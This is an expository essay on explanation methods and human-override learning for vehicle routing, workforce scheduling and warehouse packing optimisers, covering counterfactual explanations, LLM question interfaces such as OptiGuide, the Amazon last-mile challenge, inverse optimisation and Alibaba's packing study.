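The shortest answer is not always helpful. In one London example, a driver asks why the route does not pass through a particular place. A simple version of the method needs 11 changes to explain this, and the improved version needs four. But part of the improved answer is that the Strand, a main road, "is not closed to traffic". This is true, and closing the Strand would change the route, but few drivers would accept it as a reason.

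Vos and Lutz (2026), in *Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation*, solve a similar problem for wheelchair users in Amsterdam, whose routes also depend on kerb heights and pavement widths. Their method was the fastest in a competition that scored solution quality and speed, averaging 9 seconds, and came fourth for quality. That is fast enough for planning a trip but slow for someone already at a junction.

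Schild and colleagues also compare today's route with the best route on clear roads, which may not be the driver's usual one, because someone who commutes at eight every morning is used to rush-hour traffic. The method could use typical rush-hour times instead of clear-road times, but then some roads would be faster today than usual, and the programme assumes that traffic only adds delay. For example, the method could not explain a route that changed because a road past a school was unusually quiet during the holidays.

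### CLEMO and small changes to the inputs

CLEMO, the method Otto and colleagues propose in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, shows which inputs a plan is most sensitive to. It solves about 1,000 copies of a problem, each with slightly different inputs, such as distances or customer demands. It then fits simple formulas that predict the plan and its score from the inputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

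Fitting a separate formula to each part of the plan can produce nonsense. In a small example from Otto and colleagues, formulas fitted this way predicted a solution that exceeded a limit of 10 by 17%. CLEMO therefore adds a penalty when the predicted plan breaks a constraint or does not match the predicted score. Otto and colleagues call meeting both conditions coherence, and they make it a soft requirement because there may be no simple formula that fully meets it.

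The penalty worked well on knapsack problems, which are similar to the choice of bicycle parts. It reduced constraint violations by more than 99%, while prediction errors rose by 10% to 12% according to the paper's table, or roughly 20% according to its text. On a delivery problem with 16 customers and four vehicles, it reduced constraint violations by only about 3% and mismatches with the score by about 5%, so the formulas still often described routes that no van could drive.

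The main finding was that total cost in that delivery problem depended mostly on the distance to customers far from the depot, which a planner would already know. It was also slow to compute. The routing software searched for five seconds per solution, so producing 1,000 solutions one after another would take about 83 minutes.

CLEMO is also unsuited to explaining why a route has changed. Suppose it varied the crash delay between 6 and 14 minutes. The usual route would take 30 to 38 minutes and the alternative would always be faster, so the formula would give the crash no influence on the choice. That is correct for small changes to today's traffic, but it would mislead a driver who wanted to know the reason for the detour. The method is more useful to a planner who wants to know which estimates to check before relying on a plan.

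### RouteExplainer and the purpose of each leg

The methods for road navigation explain a path between two points. A delivery driver is more likely to ask why one stop comes before another. *RouteExplainer* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question. If the driver asks why the van goes from B to C and not to D, the software keeps the route up to B, sends the van to D, and plans the rest as well as it can. It compares the two routes' travel times and the number of stops each can still reach in time. The language model GPT-4 turns the comparison into text.

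RouteExplainer also labels each leg of the route with an "intention", such as keeping the route short or arriving within a time window. To choose the label, the software solves the problem again without the time windows, keeping the earlier stops fixed. If the next leg stays the same, its label is route length, and if it changes, the label is time. A neural network learns to imitate this rule because a routing solver usually takes minutes to label 10,000 routes, while the network takes at most about three seconds.

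These labels can be wrong even when the network imitates the rule perfectly. The van drove past the house to reach the clinic because of the clinic's opening hours. Without time limits, both orders of stops cover 18 km, so the solver could return either. If it happened to put the clinic first, the rule would label that leg as keeping the route short, which was not the reason for it.

The network adds errors of its own. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the rule, it scored between about 67 and 95, and did worst on problems with three possible labels. The solver may also find a poor continuation for the driver's alternative, which would make the original route look better than it is.

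Kikuta and colleagues judged the written explanations themselves, using a day trip around Kyoto. A tourist asks why the route goes from the Fushimi Inari shrine to the Ginkaku-ji temple and not to Kiyomizu-dera. The answer is that going to Kiyomizu-dera instead would mean missing the Kyoto Geishinkan, where the tourist had planned a guided tour and lunch. This is a good contrastive explanation, and it depends more on comparing the routes than on the labels.

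Comparing finished routes shows how much better or worse a choice makes the route, but not how the software made that choice. The difference matters most when a neural network builds the route. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, found that one such network tends to sweep clockwise around the map and another anticlockwise, whatever the layout of the stops. A faithful explanation of why such a network chose the next stop might have to mention that pattern, but a driver deciding whether to follow the route probably needs the comparison more.

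### No evidence from drivers

None of the papers on these explanation methods reports testing whether seeing the explanations changes how people follow, correct or question routes. Schild and colleagues measured the length of their explanations, and Otto and colleagues measured accuracy, coherence and stability. Short explanations are probably easier to read, but in the commuting example the shorter one was sometimes the misleading one.

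Alsheeb and Brandão cite one study with some bearing on adoption. They report that Chazette and colleagues found that explanations suited to the situation led people to use a navigation system more and to be more satisfied with its routes. This finding doesn't show what happens when a route is wrong.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether Schild and colleagues' method improves drivers' judgement. They could give drivers a simulated commute in which some of the reported crashes had already cleared, and show only half the drivers the reason for each detour. Those drivers could check the reason against a traffic camera or a radio bulletin. The explanations would have helped if these drivers rejected more of the unnecessary detours than the others did and still accepted the necessary ones.

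## Answering a planner's "why not" and "what if" questions

A navigation system that explains a detour has to find the few delays that mattered among thousands. Explaining a plan is easier when a planner asks "why not?", because the planner has named an alternative. The software can add that alternative as a constraint, solve the problem again and compare the two plans. It can also adjust the rest of the plan to fit the change, which people who moved customers by hand at Monash had to do themselves.

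### Customer K and van 2

Suppose an optimiser has planned tomorrow's deliveries for three vans. The plan covers 100 km and puts customer K on van 1. The planner expected K on van 2, whose driver has served K for years, and asks, "Why is K not on van 2?"

Let f(x) be the distance of plan x, X the set of plans that meet every hard constraint, and A the set of plans with K on van 2. The optimiser found the original plan by minimising f(x) over X. To answer the question, it minimises f(x) over the plans that are in both X and A, and compares the results:

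extra cost = (shortest distance in both X and A) − (shortest distance in X).

If both searches are exact, the extra cost can't be negative, because every plan in the smaller set was also available the first time.

Here the second search finds no valid plan. Van 2 has to wait for a pallet and can't leave before 9:30. The drive to K takes at least 40 minutes, so the van couldn't reach K before 10:10, and the company's records show that K accepts deliveries only until 10:00. The planner needs to know which constraints clash.

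*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard tool for this, the irreducible infeasible subset, which is a set of constraints that no plan can meet together, although some plan could meet the rest if any one were dropped. Here the set has four constraints: K goes on van 2, the van leaves no earlier than 9:30, the drive takes at least 40 minutes, and K closes at 10:00. The van's capacity and the other customers are not in the set, so the planner can ignore them.

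The software can also calculate the smallest change that would remove the clash. If each constraint has the form aᵢx ≤ bᵢ, it loosens the limits by amounts δᵢ and solves

minimise Σ δᵢ, subject to aᵢx ≤ bᵢ + δᵢ and δᵢ ≥ 0.

Here the smallest change is ten minutes, either at K's door or at the depot. Chen and colleagues point out that some limits are easier to change than others, so the formula can weight them differently. K might agree to stay open ten minutes longer, but nobody can shorten the drive.

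The planner knows that K now accepts deliveries until noon. They could spot that the record is out of date because the answer included the 10:00 limit.

| What the planner says | What the software changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why is K not on van 2? | Adds a constraint: K on van 2 | No valid plan, because K closes at 10:00 |
| K accepts deliveries until noon | Corrects the data and removes the added constraint | Best plan is still 100 km, with K on van 1 |
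| Then why is K not on van 2? | Adds the constraint again | 108 km, or 8 km more |
| 8 km is worth paying for a familiar driver | Adds a credit for familiar drivers to the objective | K moves to van 2 |

After the correction, the software also has to solve the original problem again, because the wrong closing time could have lengthened that plan too. If the best plan had fallen to 95 km, using the familiar driver would have added 13 km, not 8.

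In the last reply, the planner corrects the objective, which had counted only kilometres. A rule that K always goes on van 2 would be a crude correction, because it might add 40 km on a bad day. A credit of 10 km for each customer who gets a familiar driver would lower the 108 km plan's score to 98, so the optimiser would choose it. It would still send another driver when the detour was too long. However, the reply shows only that the planner values a familiar driver at 8 km or more. Somebody with authority over the budget still has to decide whether the planner is right and choose the credit.

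A conflict set is more useful for correcting data than the answer "8 km more" alone, because it gives the planner specific figures to check, though only those involved in the conflict.

### When a forced change gives a better plan

With a heuristic, both searches may stop short of the best plan, so the reported difference may be wrong:

reported difference = true difference + excess in the forced plan − excess in the original plan,

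where the excess is how much longer a plan is than the best plan of its kind. Suppose the best plan overall is really 95 km, and the best plan with K on van 2 is 99 km.

| Original plan found (km) | Plan found with K on van 2 (km) | Reported difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 99 | +4 | +4 |
| 95 | 108 | +13 | +4 |
| 100 | 108 | +8 | +4 |
| 100 | 99 | −1 | +4 |

In the last row, forcing K onto van 2 makes the plan shorter. This can happen because many heuristics improve a plan in small steps and stop when no small step helps. The added constraint makes the search restart from a different plan, which may lead to a shorter one.

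The planner should use the 99 km plan, since it meets every constraint and is shorter than the original. The 95 km plan has K on another van, so the planner should not conclude that K belongs on van 2. The sensible next step is to remove the constraint and continue the search from the 99 km plan. If such surprises are frequent, the company should give the optimiser more time or find a better one.

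The second and third rows are more worrying because the extra cost looks plausible, so the planner might reject a good idea as too expensive. If a heuristic finds no valid plan with K on van 2, that does not prove that none exists. The software should therefore distinguish "impossible" from "not found in the time available".

### Why Ellen is not doing task 27

The French company DecisionBrain sells software that assigns jobs to mobile workers and plans their routes. Its clients often ask why a plan looks the way it does, and answering takes time because somebody has to study the case first. *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations* (Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to automate these answers.

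The planner asks a question by filling in one of 16 templates, which cover adding a job to someone's day, swapping one job for another, and reordering jobs. In the paper's main example, a worker called Ellen passes close to task 27, which nobody is doing, on her way from task 17 to task 8. The planner asks, "Why is Ellen not performing task 27 just after task 17?"

Lerouge and colleagues turn this into the question of whether a valid plan exists that includes the change and is better than the current one. In their problem, a plan is better if it has more total working time on jobs, with travel time as the tie-breaker. Their "foil model" combines the original constraints, the planner's alternative and a requirement to improve on the current plan. If a plan satisfies all of these, the planner learns that the current plan was not the best and is offered the new one. Otherwise, the planner receives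 a justification of the current plan.

The software can answer most questions without solving this model in full. It calculates the earliest time Ellen could start the extra job after her previous ones, and the latest time she could start it and still finish the rest. If the earliest time is later than the latest, the job does not fit. Ellen could finish task 27 at 4:37 pm at the earliest, but it must end by 3:00 pm, so she would be 97 minutes late.

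Some templates cover many alternatives, such as doing task 27 at any point in Ellen's day. If no alternative works, the text describes only the one that comes closest to working. That keeps the answer short, but the planner has to trust that the software checked the others.

Most of the templates also leave other workers' schedules unchanged, so "impossible" means only that the change can't be made without altering those schedules. For example, van 2 might have room for K if another of its customers moved to van 3. Solving the whole problem again would reveal that exchange, but asking about van 2 alone would not.

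The researchers tested the speed of their method on 96 plans built from DecisionBrain's data, with 17 to 80 workers and 55 to 2,014 jobs. They asked 40 random questions per template for each plan and allowed 15 seconds per answer. For 13 of the templates, answers took less than a quarter of a second on average, and the slowest took under four seconds. The other three templates allow the software to reorder a worker's whole day, and for these it finished 70% to 91% of answers in time. This is fast enough for a planner at a desk, but the researchers did not test whether planners understood the answers or made better decisions with them.

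### From "why not" to "how to"

*Designing and generating user-centered explanations* (Lerouge, 2023) continues Ellen's case with two more questions. The planner first asks what would happen if task 27 could end as late as 4:37 pm. The plan would still fail, because Ellen would finish task 8 at 5:24 pm, after its 4:40 pm deadline. Removing one clash has revealed another, which is common with conflict sets because the software usually shows one at a time.

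The planner then asks how to make the change possible by altering at most two time limits. The software calculates that extending task 27's limit to 4:37 pm and task 8's to 5:24 pm would be enough, and that the new plan would be better than the current one. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Workforce Scheduling and Routing Problems*, Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues (2023) find such answers by minimising the number and size of the changes to the data. They argue that the user should decide which data the software may change, because a time window may be negotiable in one business and fixed in another.

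A "how to" answer can save a planner several rounds of questions. In Ellen's case, it identifies two customers to phone. But a planner keen to fit in task 27 could enter the new times without phoning anyone, and the plan would look valid until Ellen arrived at a locked door. A company that lets planners change these times should record who confirmed each change.

Lerouge also built a prototype interface that lets planners save any valid alternative, even one that scores worse than the current plan. He did this because planners may judge plans by criteria the objective leaves out, such as K's familiar driver. Saved alternatives would give the company a record of what its planners prefer, but the prototype does not use them to change the objective.

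### OptiGuide and questions in plain language

Templates limit planners to questions that somebody anticipated. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, a Microsoft system meant to remove that limit by accepting questions in ordinary English.

OptiGuide uses a language model to translate between the planner and a conventional solver, which does the optimisation. In the paper's example, a coffee company's planner asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. The language model receives the question with examples of similar questions and the code that answers them, then writes a line of code that sets shipments on that route to zero. A component called the safeguard checks the code and returns it to the model for another attempt if it fails. The solver then finds a new plan, and the language model describes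 the result in words. For customer K, the code would add the constraint that K goes on van 2.

The researchers tested OptiGuide on five types of problem, including coffee distribution and finding the shortest tour of several places. They generated sets of similar questions, usually 10 to 30 per set, and counted a set as passed only if the system answered every question in it correctly. The language model GPT-4 passed 93% of the time with ten examples from the same set, at most 84% with ten examples from other sets, and 59% with no examples.

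Passing a whole set is a strict standard, so the share of individual questions answered correctly was probably higher. But questions within a set differed mainly in wording and in details such as the supplier named. The 93% therefore measures how well OptiGuide handles familiar questions, and planners may most need help with unfamiliar ones.

Microsoft connected OptiGuide to the optimiser that decides which servers go to which of its data centres, and when. Planners review those decisions and can override them. Before OptiGuide, answering one "what if" question could take more than three operators and an on-call engineer. Li and colleagues report positive early feedback from planners and engineers.

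Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, describe the later deployment. It still used GPT-4, was about 90% accurate, and supported only the most common "what if" questions. Planners could see a list of the types of question it accepted, so Microsoft had partly returned to templates. The company estimated that the system cut the time planners spent investigating these decisions by about 23%, but the paper does not explain how the company calculated this.

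An accuracy of 90% is less reassuring when one question leads to another. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, all five answers in a chain will be right only 59% of the time. For the three questions in Ellen's case, the chance is 73%.

### Later systems

OptiChat, which Chen and colleagues built at Purdue University, reduces the code that the language model has to write by answering many questions with functions the researchers wrote in advance. It generates new code for the rest. OptiChat grew out of a system that *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) introduced to explain why a problem had no valid plan.

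OptiChat answers a "what if" question by changing the data, for instance by cutting an emissions limit by 10%, and a "why not" question by adding a constraint on the plan. In one example, a user asks why the plan does not include a steam boiler or a furnace. OptiChat requires at least one of them, solves again and reports that the cost would rise from $0.673 million to $1.329 million.

*ORPilot* (2026) similarly distinguishes changes in data from changes in structure, for a practical reason. If a user changes only a figure in the data, the software can solve the problem again without using the language model, so there is no new code that could contain errors. The paper also proposes an agent that would sort plain-language requests into these two types, but does not test it.

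*Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) tested 11 general-purpose language models on 561 tasks that required writing a whole optimisation model from a description. The language models obtained the correct objective value in 69.1% of cases. This result is not directly comparable with Microsoft's figures. Adding one constraint to a model that experts have already written should be easier, and language models newer than GPT-4 may do it better than Microsoft's figures suggest. But the result is a good reason not to let a language model rebuild the whole problem every time a planner asks a question.

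### A wrong question or a wrong answer

A language-model interface can mistranslate the planner's question, so that the solver returns a correct answer to a different question. Even when it translates the question correctly, it can write an answer that the solver's result does not support.

Planners' questions are easy to mistranslate. In an example from Li and colleagues, a planner who asks to install a server "fifteen days earlier" could mean earlier than today, the planned date or the deadline. They also saw the language model write code that ran but was completely wrong, for instance because it failed to match a name. OptiGuide's safeguard catches code that fails to run, but it can miss valid code that answers the wrong question.

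The table shows how both kinds of error could affect the question about K, whose move to van 2 really adds 8 km.

| Error | What the planner reads | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: the code bans K from van 1, so the solver picks van 3 | Moving K adds 3 km | See whether K is on van 2 in the new plan |
| Translation: the code misspells K's name and adds no constraint | Moving K adds nothing | See whether K is on van 2 in the new plan |
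| Translation: the code also fixes every other customer's van | Moving K adds 12 km | List every difference between the old and new constraints |
| Wording: the text misstates the result | Moving K adds 80 km | Compare each number with the solver's output |
| Wording: the text invents a cause | Van 2 is full | Remove the capacity limit and see whether moving K still adds 8 km |

Software could run most of these checks automatically. Checking the stated causes is the most important test of the wording. A solver's result of 108 km does not explain why the plan is longer, but a language model can easily add a plausible, invented reason to that correct number. Lerouge's templates avoid much of this danger by inserting calculated values into fixed sentences.

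Showing planners how the software interpreted their question is a useful check, but they may not notice a subtle change in its meaning. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) describes a case from data analysis. A user asked about weeks with high promotional activity, and GPT-5 chose its own cut-off for "high" when it built the interface. The interface displayed the cut-off prominently, but the user had no way to tell that it selected different weeks from the ones they meant. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest that the software should ask for clarification of ambiguous questions before it calculates anything.

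A faulty translation can also produce correct results. If the code wrongly limits van 2 to 10 stops and tomorrow's best plan gives it nine, the distance will still be right. The same code could give a wrong answer the next day, when the van needs 11. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) therefore proposes checking the parts of a generated model separately, as well as its final result.

Some questions contain a mistake, as when a planner might ask why K is on van 3 when K is actually on van 1. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) warns that language models tend to accept such a premise without checking it, and could then explain something that never happened. The paper's method calculates the reasons first and then uses the language model to put them into words. Looking up K in the plan before answering would be a simple safeguard.

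None of these checks would have revealed that K's closing time was out of date, because they all rely on the company's records being correct. A fluent answer that left out the 10:00 limit would have made that error harder to find.

### Faster answers and better decisions

The two Microsoft papers report accuracy, time saved and what planners thought of the system, but neither measures whether planners made better decisions with it. Simchi-Levi and colleagues quote planners who were glad to stop filing requests with the engineering team, which is a benefit even if every decision stays the same.

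Getting answers in minutes instead of days could make planners' decisions better or worse. Planners can question more of the plan, and some of those questions will expose bad data. But if the optimiser is good, most answers will favour its plan over the planner's alternative. The planner may then stop asking and miss the next outdated record.

Planners also tend to ask about what surprises them. If the wrong closing time had put K on van 2, where the planner expected it, the planner would have had no reason to ask. A fair test of these systems would therefore include errors in parts of the plan that look normal and count how many the planners found.

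## Amazon drivers and Alibaba packers: correcting an optimiser from overrides

A planner who asks why customer K is not on van 2 can correct the optimiser during the conversation. Drivers and packers rarely have time for a conversation, but their employer can record what they do and adjust the software until its recommendations are closer to their choices, without anyone having to explain anything. UPS did a simple version of this when it added each customer's usual place in the route to ORION's objective. Researchers have tried more ambitious versions with routes from Amazon's drivers and with packers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba.

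### Routes to imitate

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a competition to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that 229 teams entered and 48 qualified to submit a final model. Amazon gives its drivers a computed route, but they often depart from it. In its announcement, the company attributed this to knowledge that drivers have and the software lacks, such as where to park and which stops are convenient to serve together.

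Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, describe the data and the entry that won them the $100,000 top prize. Amazon released 6,112 routes from 17 US depots, averaging 148 stops each. The data included travel times, delivery windows, parcel sizes and the order in which the driver actually visited the stops. Amazon rated 2,718 of the routes "high" quality without saying why. It held back another 3,072 routes for the final test.

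Amazon scored each predicted route with the formula

score = SD × ERPₙₒᵣₘ / ERPₑ.

SD measures how far the predicted order of stops differs from the driver's. ERPₙₒᵣₘ measures the difference in travel time, and ERPₑ counts the edits needed to turn one order into the other, so ERPₙₒᵣₘ divided by ERPₑ is the average travel time per edit. Mixing up two stops on the same street therefore raises the score much less than mixing up two at opposite ends of town. A perfect match scores 0.

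This score rewards matching the driver's route, so an entry that found a quicker route did worse than one that reproduced the driver's detours. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the challenge for leaving out the cost of the route, which companies also care about. Cook and colleagues found that on 1,107 high-quality routes without failed deliveries, drivers spent an average of 204 minutes travelling between stops, 12.9% more than the 181 minutes of the quickest possible routes.

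### The order of zones

Amazon divides each delivery area into zones with codes such as A-2.1D. An average route covers about 20 zones with seven stops each, and drivers usually finish one zone before starting the next. They also tend to follow the pattern in the codes. One driver served A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then returned through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C.

Cook and colleagues turned such patterns into soft constraints, and the predictions improved with each one they added.

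| How the software orders the stops | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.915 |
| Shortest travel time | 0.070 |
| Also finishes each zone before the next | 0.048 |
| Also keeps zones with similar codes together | 0.038 |
| Also visits them in the order of their codes | 0.028 |
| Also copies the order of zones from a similar past route | 0.020 |
| Uses the driver's actual order of zones, known in advance | 0.005 |

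These scores are for the 1,107 routes and come from a version of the software that the team improved after the competition. The original entry scored 0.0248 on the hidden routes, ahead of the runner-up's 0.0353.

The runner-up's report, *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023), shows that the order of stops within a zone mattered little. The average score was still about 0.02 when the zones were in the right order but the stops within each were shuffled.

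Drivers may not have chosen the order of zones themselves, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from their overrides. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) notes that Amazon usually expects drivers to complete one zone of a planned route before moving to another. Amazon did not release the planned routes, so nobody outside the company could compare them with the driven ones. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their software may have recovered Amazon's planning process rather than the drivers' departures from it.

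Knowledge about parking or a locked gate would mostly affect individual stops, but the data contain few examples of the same stop or street on different days, and Amazon altered the coordinates to protect customers' privacy. The challenge therefore shows that software can predict driven routes quite well, but not how much of what the software learned was a correction.

### Working backwards from a route

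Inverse optimisation starts with a route that somebody chose and looks for an objective that would make it the best one, whereas an optimiser normally starts with the objective and looks for the best route. In the notation used earlier for the van, the software takes the driver's route x̂ and looks for weights θ for which f(x̂; θ) ≤ f(x; θ) for every permitted route x.

Suppose a driver could cover 40 km with three zone changes but prefers to drive 44 km with one. If each change costs the driver the equivalent of c kilometres, the choice makes sense when

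44 + c ≤ 40 + 3c,

so c must be at least 2. The choice sets no upper limit, and a cost of 50 km per change would explain it just as well. Only a morning on which the driver accepts extra changes can show that c is not enormous.

Real drivers are also inconsistent. Say the driver makes the same choice on four mornings, but on the fifth takes 40 km with three changes when 41 km with one was available. That choice makes sense only if c is at most 0.5, so no single value fits all five mornings. The software can still add up how much worse each chosen route scores than the alternative, and choose the value of c that makes the total smallest.

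| Assumed cost of a zone change (km) | Shortfall on each of the first four mornings | Shortfall on the fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best estimate is 2 km. The fifth morning remains unexplained, and the driver may have had a good reason that isn't in the data.

Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, applied the idea to the Amazon routes after the competition. Instead of one cost per zone change, they learned a separate cost for travelling between each pair of zones, starting from the straight-line distance. Their software takes one driven route at a time and computes the best order of zones at the current costs. It then lowers the cost of links that only the driver used and raises the cost of links that only the computed route used:

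new θ = max(0, θ − η(x̂ − x*)).

Here x̂ represents the driver's route and x* the computed route. Each contains a 1 for every link its route uses and a 0 for every other link. The number η sets the step size. The software goes through all the routes five times.

If every link had zero cost, all routes would tie and any driver's route would look optimal. To avoid this, the method requires each alternative to cost more than the driver's route by a margin, which is larger when the two routes share fewer links. The software includes that margin when it computes x*.

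This general approach scored 0.0535, which would have placed 11th among the 48 finalists. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues then added penalties for breaking the patterns in the zone codes, some of which contestants had already noticed. The score improved to 0.0302, enough for second place. With a fifth of the data it was 0.0334, still second, and a faster solver could learn almost equally good costs for the largest depot in under 13 minutes, so a company could update such a model every night.

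The software still put about 32% of zones in the wrong position, although usually close to the right one. The largest improvement came from people studying the codes and deciding which patterns to include. Inverse optimisation can estimate how much a consideration matters to drivers, but only after someone has added it to the objective.

### Rules as well as costs

A more recent method lets the software select from many candidate rules. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, test it on a simulated factory planner who maximises total return but never lets a facility make more than five products. A model without that rule gave equal weight to total return, return per unit and production time, which shows that omitting a rule can make the learned weights misleading. A model that could include a limit on the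 number of products correctly set it at five and predicted the plans almost perfectly.

Using distances alone, Holani and colleagues scored 0.0633 on the Amazon data. Learning costs between zones reduced the score to 0.0571, and adding learned rules about groups of zones reduced it to 0.0533. Without the rules, predicted routes crossed between the larger groups 24% to 32% more often than the drivers did. With them, the number of crossings was within 4% of the drivers'.

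The score is much worse than the 0.0302 that Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues achieved, but a manager can read and object to a rule that rewards staying within a group of zones. A table of several hundred costs between zones would be much harder to check. Rules are therefore more useful if the company wants to correct the objective and not just copy the routes.

Both methods learn one set of preferences per depot, so they average together a driver who hates crossing a busy road and a colleague who doesn't mind. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) presents a method that instead learns how preferences vary, but tests it on synthetic ride-sharing data and leaves delivery routes for future work. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that most machine-learning methods for route choice predict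 routes without trying to estimate how unattractive each road seems to the individual driver.

### Alibaba's larger boxes

Unlike Amazon's data, Alibaba's include a record of the recommendation and a randomised test of what happens when the company changes it. Software in Alibaba's warehouses tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to fill the boxes tightly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing.

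The researchers distinguish two kinds of departure. In an "information deviation", the packer uses private information to find a better solution. For example, a packer can feel that a coat will squash down and fit a smaller box. In a "complexity deviation", the packer is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly. For example, ten items may fit a box only if each goes in at a particular angle, and a busy packer may take a larger box after two failed attempts.

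A packer who closes a smaller box than the software recommended has found a better solution, provided nothing inside breaks. A switch to a larger box is harder to interpret. The new algorithm uses machine learning to predict which packages packers are likely to put in a larger box than recommended, and changes the recommendation for those packages in advance.

Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or Alibaba's original one. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the change saved time, and stronger evidence than a rise in adoption alone.

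For every 1,000 targeted packages, the new algorithm prevented about 57 switches and saved as much time as it takes to pack 45 average packages. If the whole saving came from preventing switches, each switch must have added about four fifths of the average packing time. That is possible if the packer has to empty the box and start again, but the new recommendations may also have made the work easier for packers who would have managed with the original box.

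Larger boxes use more cardboard and more space in the lorry, so it doesn't pay to recommend them everywhere. Let p be the chance that a packer rejects the smaller box, e the extra cost of the larger one, and r the cost of the time lost in switching. Recommending the smaller box leads to an expected extra cost of p(e + r), while recommending the larger one costs e. The larger box is therefore the better recommendation when

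r > e(1 − p)/p.

If a larger box costs 5 cents more and p is 29.5%, the lost time has to be worth at least 12 cents. At 5.8%, it would have to be worth 81 cents. The prediction matters because the change that helps with awkward packages would waste cardboard on ordinary ones. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article from the university of one of the researchers, reports that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

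For complexity deviations, planning around the packers corrects a real flaw in the original objective, which ignored how difficult an order is to pack. This approach suits information deviations less well. If packers keep taking a larger box because the database has the wrong height for a teapot, Alibaba should correct the height, because predicting the switch would hide the error in every order that includes the teapot.

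### Four reasons for the same detour

The same question arises with the driver who prefers a 44 km route with one zone change. Inverse optimisation gives a penalty of at least 2 km per zone change whatever the driver's reason, but the company should respond differently to different reasons.

| Why the driver takes the longer route | What the company should do | What would support this reason |
|---|---|---|
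| Knowledge: school traffic blocks the road between two zones | Correct the travel time | The driver takes the shorter route in the school holidays |
| Habit: the driver has always gone that way | Keep the objective and show the driver the saving | Drivers new to the area take the shorter route |
| Convenience: the parcels are shelved by zone | Count the time spent searching, or load the van differently | The preference disappears when the loading changes |
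| Fear: a manager counts departures from the zone order | Change the target | The preference disappears when the manager stops counting |

In the last case, the software would learn the company's own target and treat it as the driver's preference. Convenience is the hardest to judge. A driver may change the route to avoid searching the van, which saves the company time too, or to pass a favourite café, which benefits only the driver. The recorded route may look the same either way.

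Studies of retailers suggest that none of these reasons can be assumed. The summary *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by overriding them when past data was scarce or uncertainty was high, but could make them worse under pressure from stakeholders or with badly designed incentives. In a field experiment at the online fashion retailer Zalando, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that manual changes to an algorithm's prices could harm commercial performance. They conclude that the company should block such changes for products where it expects the algorithm to do especially well. Software that learned from all these overrides equally would also learn some of the mistakes, and at Zara it could not have distinguished overrides made out of habit from those made out of concern for shop space.

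*HCRide* (2025), a paper on assigning passengers to ride-hailing drivers, also builds the ambiguity into a definition. It counts a region as one a driver likes if the driver has visited it more often than a set threshold. A driver whom the app has repeatedly sent to the airport would then seem to like the airport, and the app could send the driver there again on that basis.

### Would asking help?

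The simplest remedy would be to ask drivers why they rejected a recommendation, but datasets used to predict compliance don't always record the reason. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025), for instance, estimates the chance that a driver will follow a route from facts about the trip and the traveller and from past trips labelled 1 for complied and 0 for deviated. A traffic manager can use those labels to choose advice that drivers are likely to follow, but not to find out what was wrong with the advice they refused.

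However, Holani and colleagues note that experts often struggle to put their reasons into words. A production planner may know from experience that mixing too many product families causes bottlenecks, but may never have stated this as a rule. Drivers who fear a penalty also have an incentive to give an acceptable reason instead of the true one.

In a hypothetical set of 100 overrides, 40 are really about parking. If 90% of those 40 drivers say so, and half of the other 60 also blame parking because it sounds respectable, then 66 drivers give that reason and it is true for 36 of them, or 55%. If drivers know that the company checks, and only a tenth of the other 60 falsely blame parking, the reason is true for 36 out of 42, or 86%. It is therefore better to ask drivers for a fact that somebody can verify, such as "no parking outside number 40 before ten", than to let them pick "parking" from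 a menu.

The company can then check a driver's stated reason against what the driver does. If the problem is parking at number 40, the driver should go back to the recommended order on days when number 40 has no parcel. But a driver who has to type an explanation for every override may follow a bad route to avoid the typing. The company would do better to ask only about overrides that are expensive or that several drivers repeat.

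### When nobody overrides

Learning from overrides fails if operators follow every recommendation. The driven route then matches the recommended one, so x̂ − x* in the update rule above is zero and the costs don't change. With the margin that Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues use, the software may even lower the cost of the recommended links further. Blind compliance would then count as agreement and reinforce a faulty objective.

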